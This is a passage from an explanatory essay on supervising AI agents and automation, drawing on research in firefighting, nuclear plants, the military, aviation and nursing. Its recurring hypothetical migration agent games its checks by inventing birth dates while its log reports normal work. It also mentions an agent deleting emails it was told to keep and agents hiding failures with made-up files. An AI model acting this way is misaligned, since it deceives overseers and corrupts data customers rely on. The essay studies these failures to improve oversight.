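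Experience also helps people notice when a situation doesn't fit. Another officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the centre of the fire, but the water had little effect. The house was very hot and strangely quiet. He had no idea why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the heat, sound and effect of the water did not go together as they usually do.

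That officer could act without an explanation because leaving the house was a safe response to almost anything. An engineer who had watched a hundred migrations might be just as uneasy about a burst of rejections that stopped by itself, and pause the run before she knew why.

The recognition model is weakest in situations that are new to everyone, which matter most here. One of the fires, at an oil pumping station, took almost a week to contain and was unlike anything the local firefighters had seen. They compared options or constructed new ones at 12 of its 22 decision points, nearly always in a group, and eventually brought in consultants. When nobody recognises the situation, people have to reason about it at Rasmussen's knowledge-based level, and they need time and colleagues to do so. Recognition therefore helps more when only the procedure writers failed to foresee a situation than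 when nobody has seen anything like it.

### Keeping, questioning and replacing an explanation

When recognition fails or turns out to be wrong, people need to revise their explanation. Klein and other colleagues later described this process in the data/frame model. A frame is a structure that connects observations, such as a mental map or a story about what caused them. A few striking observations bring a frame to mind, and the frame affects what people look for and count as relevant. At two o'clock, the engineer's frame is "a batch of bad records, now dealt with", so she watches the count of rejections and never looks at the birth dates.

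New information can lead her to do several things.

- Elaborate the frame, by adding detail that fits. She might guess that the bad records came from one old branch office.
- Preserve it, by explaining away what doesn't fit. The identical birthdays could be a fault in the alert.
- Question it, by asking what she would expect to see if it were wrong.
- Compare it with another frame, such as "the agent is filling in the missing dates", and look for an observation that only one of them predicts.
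- Replace it, and then go back over old observations that now mean something different. The end of the rejections, which had reassured her, becomes the moment when the agent began inventing data.

Preserving a frame despite contrary evidence is often right, because alerts are sometimes wrong and a person who dropped her explanation at every odd reading would never act. It becomes fixation when the explanation needs more and more excuses. The operators at Three Mile Island needed two, an old leak and leftover heat, to explain one hot pipe, and they still had no good explanation for why pressure fell while the water level rose. A supervisor can guard against fixation by counting the separate excuses her explanation needs.

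In a chapter of *Sensemaking in Safety Critical and Complex Situations* (Johnsen and Porathe, eds., 2021), Waraich applies the model to accident reports on unmanned aircraft, looking for flaws in the ground control stations that investigators may have missed. This analysis was done after the accidents, so it is not evidence that people who have learned the model notice their mistakes any sooner during an emergency.

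### Judgement inside procedures

Supporters of trained judgement can also accept procedures. Massaiu describes two models, both based on observations of nuclear crews in simulators, in which operators follow written steps and exercise judgement at the same time.

The Guidance-Expertise Model describes how operators direct their attention. In what Massaiu calls narrowing, they look only at what the procedure mentions and let it guide them, which is efficient as long as the procedure fits. In the holistic view, they interpret each step in light of what the whole plant is doing, how it got there and where it is heading. Switching is hard in both directions. A crew that returns from the holistic view to the procedure may lose its place and skip a step. The more serious problem is persistent narrowing, in which a crew starts to discuss a puzzling event, makes no progress and goes back to reading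 out steps. It then falls further behind events in the plant, which makes the holistic view even harder to reach.

Massaiu and a colleague tested the model on 74 critical decisions by four crews during simulated steam generator tube ruptures. When a crew moved to the wrong procedure, the guidance was almost always loose and the crew was almost always in persistent narrowing. Nearly all the good teamwork occurred when crews were in the holistic view. The researchers had chosen the four crews that had the most difficulty and analysed their decisions afterwards. The results fit the model, but they don't establish whether narrow attention caused the errors or whether crews narrowed their attention because they were already in trouble.

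The Model of Resilience in Situation covers a longer period and treats the crew, the procedures and the control panels as one system. For most of an emergency the crew works steadily through a set of rules, which protects it from hundreds of alarms and other distractions. As it works, it must keep asking whether it is applying the rule properly and whether the rule is still the right one. When the rule is no longer right, the crew must break off, agree on new rules and settle into following them. Massaiu calls the break a rupture. It may last minutes, while the steady phases may last hours.

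At the telephone company, the limit on failures addressed only the first question, and nobody had the job of asking the second. The model also implies a conflict in how to run a crew, because a strict chain of command probably helps people carry out the current rules and catch slips but may stop them from changing the rules in time. For more than a decade, the French nuclear industry has estimated human reliability with a method based on this model, although the model's account of crew decisions has been tested less.

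Both models fit the third reading of emergency procedures, which Massaiu sets beside the two strict ones. On this reading, procedures give operators a systematic way to reduce the risk of core damage, but operators need their own knowledge to achieve each step's purpose. They may take a step early, repeat a diagnosis or deal with a problem that the text doesn't mention. If a crew has acted on its own initiative, managers should make sure that crews can decide well in such situations, instead of rewriting the procedure or training crews to follow it more closely.

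An example from one of Massaiu's simulator studies shows why the purpose of a step matters. A procedure directed crews to send someone to measure radiation in the steam generators' sampling lines. That person then rang the control room and asked the crew to open the valves so that water would flow through the lines. One crew waited until the plant met the procedure's condition for opening the valves, forgot about the call and never opened them. The crew complied with the procedure but, without the measurement, lost a chance to correct its diagnosis.

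Massaiu concedes that some crews lack the engineering knowledge that this reading assumes, so its safety depends on their training and the organisation around them.

### What this asks of a workplace

Research on high-reliability organisations examines how some organisations do dangerous work with few serious accidents. Weick and Sutcliffe's book *Managing the Unexpected* draws five habits from this research. People in these organisations treat small failures as possible signs of larger ones, distrust simple explanations, stay in touch with the work as it happens, and practise recovering from trouble. They also let whoever knows most about a problem make the decision, regardless of rank. These ideas have reached firefighters, and the USDA Forest Service co-hosted a four-day workshop with Weick and Sutcliffe.

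Weick's paper on Mann Gulch describes a group whose leadership changed with its needs. After an aircraft crashed in the Andes, 16 members of a Uruguayan sports team survived for ten weeks. Two medical students led while the wounded needed care, the team captain led when the group needed food and water, and others came forward as the needs changed again. The survivors had weeks to work out who should lead, far longer than the minutes available to the men at Mann Gulch.

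Leaders have to prepare beforehand for situations in which time is short. Weick cites research by Robert Ginnett on airline captains whom examiners considered excellent leaders. Their first briefings were no longer than other captains', but they talked less and listened more, and they counted cabin staff and air traffic controllers as part of the crew. One told his crew that the airline assigned seats by seniority rather than competence, so he would be glad to hear about anything they noticed. By contrast, before two airliners collided at Tenerife in 1977, a copilot suspected that another aircraft was on the runway but said nothing as his captain began to take off.

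A decision can move to the person who knows most only if people know who that is. At the telephone company, the engineer has never spoken to the database owner or the duty manager. The company could list their names and numbers at the top of the runbook, with a rule that any of the three can postpone the switch-off.

Creating a position for an independent thinker is not enough. After Three Mile Island, nuclear plants added a shift technical advisor, an engineer who was supposed to give the crew expertise and a separate view of any accident. Massaiu cites studies that found these advisors often ended up helping the crew comply with its procedures in emergencies.

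### Training for situations nobody has seen

Ordinary simulator training focuses on the wrong period for developing judgement. According to Massaiu, it concentrates on carrying out procedures correctly in the first hour or so after the initial failure. Guidance for that period is usually detailed, and difficult interpretations tend to come later. In one of his studies, operators made bad decisions because they lacked engineering knowledge and were unfamiliar with how the plant behaves in different accidents.

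The NRC sponsored research on a better kind of training. *Cognitive Skill Training for Nuclear Power Plant Operational Decision Making* (Mumaw, Swatzler and colleagues, 1994) examined severe accidents, in which the core overheats beyond what the plant was designed to handle. Operators may then have less detailed guidance and less reliable instruments. The authority to decide may also move away from both the control room and the plant's technical support centre, so more depends on good communication.

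The researchers divided decision making into six processes: gathering data, interpreting the plant's present state, predicting how it will change, choosing a plan, carrying it out and learning from the result. A crew can be good at one and poor at another. For example, it might diagnose a leak correctly but fail to foresee the side effects of its remedy. The researchers wrote 12 accident scenarios to find out which skills people would need, then reviewed 19 training techniques. Some teach knowledge of the plant or ways to organise that knowledge, and others teach strategies, teamwork or how to manage one's own attention.

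They found five features that matter for effective training:

- a model of how a skilled person performs the task
- trainees who judge their own or others' performance against that model
- active work on the task itself
- support that lets trainees eventually perform the whole task
- help with managing mental workload.

The telephone company could build an exercise along these lines. An instructor replays the log of a past migration and pauses it at two o'clock. Each trainee writes down what she thinks is happening, what she expects to see next if she is right, and what she would check. She then compares her answers with those an experienced engineer gave at the same point. At first the instructor handles the phone calls and watches the clock, and later the trainee manages everything at once. The instructor should change the fault each time, because trainees who saw only false birthdays would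 learn to look for those.

Mumaw and colleagues provide an analysis and review techniques, but they do not report a trial in which trained crews outperformed others. Their list is a sensible basis for a course, but a company that adopted it would still have to find out whether its supervisors had improved.

### Whether the successes are selected

Critics can object that improvisations become famous because they succeed. If Dodge had died, people might remember him as a foreman who panicked and lit a fire in his crew's path. The operators at Three Mile Island also used their judgement when they cut the cooling water, but supporters of trained judgement rarely count that as improvisation.

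This objection weakens nearly all the evidence above to some degree. Klein and colleagues chose incidents that were challenging or unusual, including five with disappointing outcomes, and they found errors of judgement. But they relied on officers' memories, and they set out to learn how officers decide, not how often they are right. Research on high-reliability organisations has a similar weakness if it starts from organisations with good records, because others may have had the same habits and still suffered an accident. Knowing about past failures does not guarantee safety either. In 2013, twenty years after Weick's paper, a wildfire in Arizona killed 19 firefighters. *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill* (Parrish, Clark and Holloway, 2020) builds on Weick's work to examine that disaster.

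Simulators provide better evidence, because researchers can give several crews the same emergency and record everything they do. In one study of six Swedish crews, Massaiu and a colleague counted every action that a crew intentionally took without direction from the current procedure step, whether or not it helped. About 60% of these actions had good consequences for the plant. However, the researchers chose emergencies in which the written guidance was likely to fall short. The study therefore suggests that trained crews can often cope when procedures are inadequate, but it doesn't show how much harm the same freedom would do on the many days when the procedure is right.

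## The case for agents designed to coordinate with their supervisors

At two o'clock, even a well-trained engineer at the telephone company would see only that a burst of rejections in the log had stopped. The agent had a record of what happened, since it had written every false birthday itself, but nobody had designed it to report changes in how it worked. Supporters of the third view think supervision in unexpected situations usually fails for this kind of reason. Designers build machines to do a job alone, and the people responsible for a machine learn how it handled a difficulty only after something has gone wrong.

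Researchers made this argument long before language models existed. In *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity* (2004), Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues criticise planning software that takes in goals and outputs a plan as if the plan could handle every situation. They think understanding a problem and acting on it are always provisional, so people and machines have to keep revising the plan together.

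Plans from machines often fall short. Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, cite a field study of technicians who worked with an expert system, a program that uses stored knowledge to direct people through a problem. In 78% of cases the correct solution deviated from the predetermined plan, and the technicians had to supply what the machine lacked. Flight computers often left airline pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. Woods and Sarter (1998) examine such cases in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, though they accept that new cockpit technology has also brought economic and safety benefits.

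In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) recommend that designers build two basic properties, observability and directability, into agents from the beginning. Observability means that users can see what an agent is doing and will do next, relative to the state of the process. Directability means that users can redirect the agent smoothly when they see a need to.

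### What joint activity requires

*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) extends Herbert Clark's analysis of conversation to relay races, motorway traffic and surgery. It counts an activity as joint if the parties intend to work together and what each does depends on what the others do. Two musicians who play the same piece in different rooms are therefore not playing a duet. The telephone company ran its migration as if everyone were working independently, although the agent's treatment of a missing date would decide which customers got a discount.

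People who work together enter what these researchers call a Basic Compact, a largely unspoken agreement to put shared goals ahead of some private ones, to repair misunderstandings, and to tell the others before dropping out. In their example of a two-car convoy, Bob does not know the way home from a party, so he follows Alice. She must drive more slowly than usual and avoid complicated short cuts. If a third person arranged the convoy and Bob isn't sure that Alice agreed to it, he may see her turn down a side street, decide that she is lost, and leave. Alice then circles back to look for him.

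The migration agent abandoned its assigned task without telling anyone. Its job was to copy records, but when it could no longer copy some of them, it began to invent parts of them, while its log looked as if it were still doing the original job. Designers can apply this part of the compact without assuming that an agent has human commitments, by requiring it to report that a task has become impossible as stated before it substitutes another.

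Klein, Woods and colleagues doubted that any machine of their time or the foreseeable future could fully enter into such a compact. At best, they expected machines to be like a young child or a novice, taking language literally and understanding little nuance. Current agents discuss goals far more fluently than that. But an agent that agrees to an instruction may not follow it later, as Summer Yue found when OpenClaw began deleting the emails she had told it to leave alone.

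The parties must also be able to predict one another, because people can plan their own part only if they know roughly what the others will do. An agent that finds its own way round obstacles is useful because it needs less help than a fixed program, but the same ability makes it harder for its supervisors to predict. Shared routines help. They also let people interpret what a colleague has not done, a benefit that supporters of procedures seldom stress. If colleagues always ring about rejected records, then no call means no rejected records. The engineer at the telephone company read the agent's silence the same way, although nobody had established such a routine with it.

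Directability is easier to provide through simple limits than through detailed instructions. Klein, Woods and colleagues recommend policies, which are limits that people can change while a system runs, without rewriting its code or needing its cooperation. The sandbox around OpenAI's Codex works on the same principle. With a policy, the engineer could forbid the agent to write birth dates. But to have it set aside the rejected records and continue with the others, she would still need it to interpret a new instruction correctly.

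Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share and rely on. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues describe it as a process of testing and repair rather than a state in which everyone knows the same things. Common ground includes what people bring to the work, what has happened since they started, and what they can see of the present situation. Compacting an agent's memory can remove part of that history while the supervisor still assumes they both have it.

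People who share a display may still not know what the others have noticed. During an army exercise that researchers observed, an important event appeared on a large screen that everyone could see. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he phoned the man to check. In a live incident, several people may have to make such checks at once, and whether they can do so in time is a separate dispute.

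### When an agent should report trouble

An agent that reported every small difficulty would be as hard to supervise as one that reported none. The usual solution is an alarm that sounds when a measurement passes a limit. Klein, Woods and colleagues object that a rigid limit ignores context, so the alarm tends to sound too soon and too often, or too late. The migration runbook's 5% limit gave too late a signal because the agent removed the failures it was supposed to count. Claude Code's permission requests came too often, if Anthropic is right that users began approving them by reflex.

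The researchers want agents to help manage attention, which includes judging when a colleague can be interrupted. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues mention accidents in which air traffic controllers questioned pilots during a checklist and the pilots then skipped a critical step. Coordination also takes time and energy, so each party should limit its demands on the others. One message that reads "I cannot copy 300 records because they have no birth date; shall I set them aside?" takes less of the engineer's time and energy than 300 separate alerts.

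Such a question also begins what the researchers call goal negotiation. The agent's two goals, finishing by six and keeping the records accurate, came into conflict, and it settled the conflict without telling anyone. A useful report would state the conflict and the options, and would go to someone who knows what depends on the answer, in this case the duty manager.

According to Clark's "joint action ladder", a message works only if the recipient notices it, reads it, understands it and then acts on it. A fitting reply is evidence that the recipient has completed the earlier steps, since a colleague who answers "two o'clock suits me" must have read the question. People routinely rely on this inference. It is less safe with a language model, which can produce a fitting reply to "stop" while the software around it continues the task, so a supervisor needs direct evidence that the task has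 stopped.

### Conveying intent to someone out of reach

The engineer gives the agent its instructions in the evening, and the agent encounters something unexpected at night. Shattuck and Woods studied the same arrangement among soldiers, calling the person who plans from a distance the remote supervisor and the person on the spot the local actor. The remote supervisor has an overview but depends on others for the details, and when something unexpected happens, she needs those details just when the local actors are busiest. It is therefore better for her to explain the purpose of the plan in advance, so that a local actor can do what she would do in his place, than to rely on constant reporting.

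The US Army already put the commander's intent formally in writing in each operation order, so it offered a favourable test. Four battalion commanders received a brigade order and wrote their own orders from it. Four company commanders in each battalion then wrote theirs and briefed them back. An investigator studied the orders and devised two surprises for each battalion. In one, the enemy or the terrain blocked a company from its specific mission, but the company could still achieve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, a company succeeded unexpectedly easily and had to decide what to do next. The statement of intent contained enough information to guide a response to both.

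Each battalion commander said how he would expect his company commanders to respond to two surprises. The company commanders reasoned aloud on video about the same surprises, and their battalion commander judged whether their answers matched his intent. The 16 company commanders gave 32 answers in total.

The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the company commanders' 32 actions, or 53%. Shattuck and Woods then rejected six of these, leaving 11, or 34%. In three of the six, the company commander had arrived at the right action by misreading the situation. In the other three, the action was substantially different, but the battalion commander had accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines".

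Subordinates who matched their commander's intent first worked out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the intent statement and the procedures, and saw that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. Those who failed generally did not mention the intent statement. Some kept to their assigned mission even though events nearby had put the larger aim at risk, some waited for more information, and one planned a move that he had no time to complete.

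The researchers measured decisions against the battalion commander's answer rather than success in battle, so some of the mismatches may have been good decisions. They also did not compare these orders with orders that contained no statement of intent. The result is still discouraging for anyone who expects a paragraph of instructions to convey a supervisor's purpose in a new situation, since these officers shared a profession and a doctrine and could ask questions.

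One reason, according to Shattuck and Woods, is how commanders wrote their statements of intent. Doctrine required them to describe what the force had to achieve, but many described in detail how to achieve it. When an unforeseen obstacle ruled out that plan, the statement was no help. A good statement defines the range of acceptable solutions and lets the person on the spot choose among them. If it is too loose, however, several local actors may each make a reasonable choice that conflicts with what the others are doing.

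The telephone company's runbook listed steps: try again, skip duplicates, halt at 5%. A statement of intent might instead read: "By six, every record in the new database must match the old one. A missing record is better than a changed one. Nobody may switch off the old database while any record is missing or changed." This statement rules out inventing birth dates even though it doesn't mention them.

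Shattuck and Woods suggest checking that people have understood an intent by asking what they would do in hypothetical situations. Before the run, the engineer could ask the agent how it would handle a record that the new database refused. A poor answer would reveal a misunderstanding early, though a good answer would be weaker evidence of understanding than the same answer from a colleague. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, warn that an agent which accumulates memory is no longer quite the system that was tested, and that its objectives may shift under operational pressure.

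### Literal-minded machines

In December 2025, Woods applied the whole argument to AI agents in a presentation, *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025). It starts from the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines, which cannot tell whether their model of the world matches the world they are in. Such a machine does the right thing for the situation in its model, which may be harmful if the real situation is different. In the migration agent's model, a date of birth was a field that had to contain something, so entering 1 January 1900 was sensible.

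Woods argues that more capable machines can still act on the wrong model of the situation, and that they do more damage when this happens because people delegate more authority to them. He adds that modern systems consist of many layers run by different organisations, so a single breakdown can cut off services to people with no apparent connection to it, and he cites the outage at Amazon's cloud business on 20 October 2025. Running such systems is therefore mostly a problem of coordination, and he describes the present course as "racing toward safety and systems engineering malpractice".

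Two of his remedies are specific enough to apply. One is to monitor capacity for manoeuvre, a term from his theory of how systems stretch when events exceed what they were built for. Any person or machine can respond to only so much before it reaches saturation and has no capacity left. Performance may look normal until then and collapse soon after, so agents and people should watch how much capacity they have left and begin to adapt, or call for help, before it runs out.

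The margin an agent has left matters more than its current performance, as some invented figures show. Suppose that at two o'clock the agent has 900,000 records left to copy and four hours until the switch-off. At 250,000 records an hour it needs 3.6 hours, which leaves 24 minutes to spare. If its speed falls by a tenth, to 225,000 an hour, it needs all four hours. A progress bar would look much the same in both cases. If the duty manager needs an hour to postpone the switch-off safely, an alarm that sounds only once the deadline has become impossible may come too late for her. The agent should already have called her by the time its margin is down to 24 minutes. A similar gauge for an agent's working memory could give a warning before compaction.

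The other remedy is the What's Next diagram, which shows what each software agent will do next alongside other events under way. On the night of the migration, it might show the agent writing birth dates until six, the old database shutting down at six, and the billing program reading the birth dates right after that. The database owner, who knows about the false birthdays, would see at once that the billing program was about to use them.

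Woods acknowledges that such diagrams exist only as custom examples and that there are no tools for building them at scale. A program with a fixed set of modes is also easier to predict than an agent that decides its steps as it goes. A diagram drawn for the migration agent at midnight would have shown "copy records" and nothing about inventing dates. It could have shown the deadline at six, but it would have shown the agent's change of method only if something had updated the diagram when that happened.

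### Automation in eighteen aviation incidents and accidents

Woods supports his argument with a 2025 study by Rayo and colleagues, *How Automation Behaviors Helped and Hindered Abnormal Operations*. They re-analysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents using automation-centred process tracing, a method that follows the behaviour of the automated systems through each event. They looked for mismatches between what the people were doing, what the machines were doing and the actual situation, and traced how those mismatches developed and ended. Woods lists six findings.

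- Automated systems can interfere with the crew or with one another. They may counteract the crew's efforts to recover, or hide a fault in another system.
- Systems that should limit the effects of a failure can themselves fail. A missed warning delays the crew's diagnosis, and a false one can prompt the wrong action.
- Connections between systems can spread a failure, and can turn what designers intended as a backup into a shared weak point.
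- As automation becomes more complex, crews find its misbehaviour harder to diagnose, because cues are ambiguous or too many alerts bury the important one.
- Crews struggle to keep track of which system has authority over what. Changes can be hidden, and control can come back to the crew late and abruptly.
- Crews may lack time. Misbehaving automation can speed events up, and it can strike during a phase of flight that is already busy.

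Ice on the wings gives a clear case of the late return of control. Klein, Woods and colleagues describe the pattern, which they say has played a part in several incidents and accidents. Ice reduces the lift on one wing more than on the other, so the aircraft tends to roll. The autopilot corrects the roll, and the wings stay level. As more ice forms, the autopilot has to correct harder, but the crew sees level flight and has no reason to look for trouble. Eventually the autopilot approaches the limit of the correction it can apply. The crew now has to take over an aircraft that is pulling strongly to one side, without having seen the problem develop, and may lose control for a time. (Lisanne Bainbridge's older argument, that automation leaves people the hardest moments, belongs to the sceptics' case.)

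The autopilot kept the wings level as ice built up, so the pilot couldn't tell how hard it was working. A pilot who had known could have acted while the ice was still thin. Similarly, the agent kept rejections at zero by inventing dates, and the engineer saw only the lack of rejections in the log. If the agent had reported how many records it had altered to get them accepted, she could also have acted sooner.

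The study also applies when one agent checks another. Rayo and colleagues conclude that people monitoring automation that itself monitors automation need to observe new things. With OpenAI's Auto-review or Anthropic's classifier, a supervisor who sees only the blocked actions cannot tell whether the checker is missing an entire kind of harm. She would also need some view of the actions it allows.

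The study covers eighteen cases that went wrong or nearly did, so it cannot show how often automation interferes with crews. All six of its findings concern hindrance, although its title also mentions help. Flights on which the autopilot quietly prevented trouble would seldom enter such a collection. The cases make it plausible that more communicative automation would have helped, but they don't test whether it would have.

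### An experiment with nurses

Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) ran an experiment that comes closer to a test, though its result fits poorly with part of Woods's own case. They studied AI that helps nurses recognise patients who are about to need emergency care, and reported the results in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*. The participants were 450 nursing students, with varying amounts of clinical training, and 12 licensed nurses, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025).

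Each participant monitored patients remotely, through a display of vital signs, laboratory results and personal details. They reviewed ten cases under four conditions. In the first, they had no help from AI. In the second, they saw the AI's prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care. In the third, the AI marked the data relevant to the patient's condition, as a form of explanation. In the fourth, they saw both the prediction and the marked data. Participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10, and they performed well if they gave high ratings to patients heading towards an emergency and low ratings to the others.

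More accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, while the most inaccurate ones reduced it by more than 100%. These percentages describe ratings on a scale, not numbers of patients who would have come to harm, but the larger effect of wrong predictions matters for supervision. Participants could see the patient's data throughout, yet they followed the prediction even when the marked data did not support it. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said it eliminated any effect the explanations had.

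This suggests that supervisors may not catch an agent's errors just because the agent shows its reasons. The nurses could see evidence that the machine was wrong, as the operators at Three Mile Island could from a hot pipe, but both groups gave more weight to a single prominent signal.

Studies of other kinds of explanation have had more mixed results. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment in which clinicians diagnosed patients with respiratory failure. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without an explanation and by 4.4 points with a map showing which areas of the X-ray it had used. The explanations did not protect clinicians from the errors of biased models. Digital Health Insights reports a study of skin conditions in which explanations written by a language model improved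 lay people's accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, they reduced it by 21.1%, the largest fall of any form of help in the study.

Today's agents, too, usually give their supervisors written explanations from a language model. In these experiments, explanations sometimes made a correct system more useful, but they did not reliably help people notice when the system was wrong, which supervisors need to do in situations that no procedure anticipates.

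### What is left of the case for transparency

The nurse experiment tested one part of the third view. The participants judged separate cases and could not question the algorithm, redirect it or see what it would do next. The result is strong evidence against adding an explanation to a finished recommendation, but much weaker evidence against directability or the early reporting of trouble. It also raises a doubt about What's Next diagrams, because a tired supervisor who sees "copying records, on schedule" in large letters may look no further, just as the nurses looked no further than the red bar.

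A literal-minded machine will explain itself coherently even when its model of the world is wrong. Ohio State University reports that the researchers' first design principle is that a machine should convey the ways in which it is misaligned with the world, even when it is unaware of them. The machine cannot do this from its own judgement alone, but a designer can display its assumptions next to measurements that it did not produce. The engineer's screen could show the agent's claim that it had copied the records unchanged beside the number of records that differed between the two databases. At the end of the night, she would see "unchanged" next to "40,000" and would need no explanation to know that something was wrong. Supporters of better procedures would use a similar independent check to halt the run, whereas here it gives a person a reason to doubt the agent while she decides what to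 do.

The theory behind the view also has critics. *Reconsidering Common Ground* tried to use Clark's account of conversation to analyse a recorded fragment of abdominal surgery, and found the account difficult to apply. If trained observers struggle to say when a surgical team has established common ground, a designer will find it hard to write a test for whether an agent and its supervisor have done so. Observable requirements, such as reporting a change of method before making it, are easier to check.

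Direct evidence about agents is scarce. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of research on agents in nursing, found 13 reports that met its criteria, only two of which evaluated nurses and AI working together in live care. Richard and colleagues examined 240 practices for testing military systems and found that agents strain supervision because operators cannot see into them and because the agents adapt and delegate work to other agents. They left it to later research to work out how to demonstrate that people can supervise an agent, since this requires experiments with human operators, which the practices they reviewed did not include. Even thorough testing with those practices can therefore leave a buyer not knowing whether anyone can supervise the agent.

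Morey, Rayo and Woods propose to fill this gap by testing people and machines together on a range of difficult cases, in which the machine performs well, moderately and badly. Before trusting the migration agent with real records, the telephone company could give several engineers the same simulated night, with and without the agent's reports, and vary whether the agent copies the records accurately, makes occasional errors or invents dates while reporting that all is well. If the reports help the engineers only when the agent is working properly, the company should redesign them before the first real run.

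## The case that human supervisors cannot be the main safeguard

The engineers in such a trial would be alert because they would know it was a test. On an ordinary night, the engineer at the telephone company has other work to do, and every migration she remembers has finished without trouble. Supporters of the fourth view think this difference defeats most plans for human oversight. Better procedures, training and screens all depend on a person noticing a problem, understanding it and acting in time. The sceptics argue that working alongside a reliable agent makes people worse at all three, so a company can appoint a supervisor and gain very little protection.

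### What automation leaves for people to do

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) made the argument about industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control. Designers who saw the operator as unreliable tried to remove him, but left him the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including taking over when something went wrong. Taking over requires more skill than usual, and automation had removed the daily work that gave the operator his skill.

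An operator who has only watched for a long time may lose his skill at the controls and become a beginner again. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while beginners overshoot and have to correct. If the plant then responds oddly, an operator who is out of practice cannot easily tell whether it is faulty or he has misjudged his own correction.

His knowledge of the plant fades too. People recall quickly only what they use often. They also learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge mentions a worry that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. If the telephone company's engineer used to copy databases herself, the company may also be relying on skills from that work, which her successor will never have done.

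An operator who only watches also lacks a detailed picture of what the plant is doing. People who controlled a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture, but an operator doesn't have that time in an emergency.

Bainbridge cites experiments on vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. This weakens the hope, which supporters of trained judgement might hold, that an engineer who has watched many migrations will recognise a bad one. Automatic alarms therefore have to do the monitoring, but somebody still has to notice when the alarms fail. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A computer may also weigh more factors, and faster, than any person can, so the operator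 cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to do anything. As an invented example, suppose the engineer supervises 150 runs a year and 2% of them go wrong, which gives her three failures a year to learn from. With this practice she catches 80% of them, so harmful failures get past her in 0.4% of runs. The company then improves the agent until only 0.2% of runs go wrong. She now sees a failure about once every three years and, out of practice, catches only 10%, so harmful failures get past her in 0.18% of runs.

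The company is safer than before, so the argument is no reason to prefer a worse agent. But nearly all the safety now comes from the agent. If managers assumed that the supervisor still caught 80% of failures, they would estimate the risk at 0.04%, less than a quarter of the true figure.

### Slow to take over

People can also lose track of a situation long before they lose their skills. When an automated system fails, people who have only been monitoring it are handicapped in taking over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied it using a navigation task that people performed with help from an expert system. When the expert system failed, slower decisions were associated with low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was going on. Endsley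 and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from actively working on the problem to passively receiving information about it. People who kept more control over the task lost less awareness.

In a later experiment with 30 people, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), participants recovered worse from an automation failure if the automation had been carrying out the task for them. Both results suggest leaving people some of the work. However, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* notes that few studies had examined this remedy systematically, with mixed results.

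These were laboratory tasks, and the clearest finding is about delay. Delay matters at the telephone company, where the agent writes more false birthdays every minute. But a slow decision can still be correct, and the experiments provide little evidence on whether people who have been watching can eventually explain a failure nobody has seen before.

### The argument applied to AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. Their case has five premises:

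1. The person who supervises an agent is often also its user, with a task to finish.
2. The agent produces more material than she can review while it runs.
3. It asks for approval so often that she stops paying close attention.
4. The more she relies on it, the more she loses the skills she needs to judge it.
5. Developers may train later versions on her approvals, which teaches the agent to please an inattentive supervisor.

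They conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

The first premise is that the user of an agent has conflicting jobs. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase "human in the loop" to three traditions. In aviation, the human prevents accidents. With autonomous weapons, the human authorises grave actions, and in machine learning, the human supplies feedback that improves the system. The user inherits all three jobs, but she also wants her report written or her database copied, and she delays that work every time she stops to check.

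The supervisor also has too much to check. An agent produces plans, reasoning, tool choices and messages to other programs, and some of this changes or disappears as it works. It may also misreport what a tool returned. She may be unable to find out even something as simple as why it dropped one plan for another.

Constant requests then lead to approval fatigue, in which people keep approving but stop checking closely. The high approval rate that Anthropic reported is consistent with such fatigue but does not prove it. Mitchell and colleagues explain the fatigue with the theory that people have two ways of thinking, one quick and habitual, the other slow and deliberate. Routine approvals encourage the quick way, and people do not easily switch to the slow one in the middle of a task, as an unanticipated situation requires.

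The fifth premise is that supervisors' inattention may shape how agents behave. Developers often train models on people's ratings and judge deployed agents by whether users approve of their work. A tired supervisor approves confident summaries that are easy to skim, so training may produce more of them, even if no developer intends it. Such summaries make it still easier to approve work without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which agents concealed failures by substituting other sources for ones they could not reach, or by making up files. An agent that could predict what its supervisor never inspects could hide its failures there.

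The first three premises are enough to show that one busy person is an unreliable check on an agent's routine actions, even if nobody loses a skill. There is still little evidence for the fourth. Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop potential and do not demonstrate it in a deployed agent. They recommend comparing approvals with an independent measure of whether the work was right, which could also weaken the loop.

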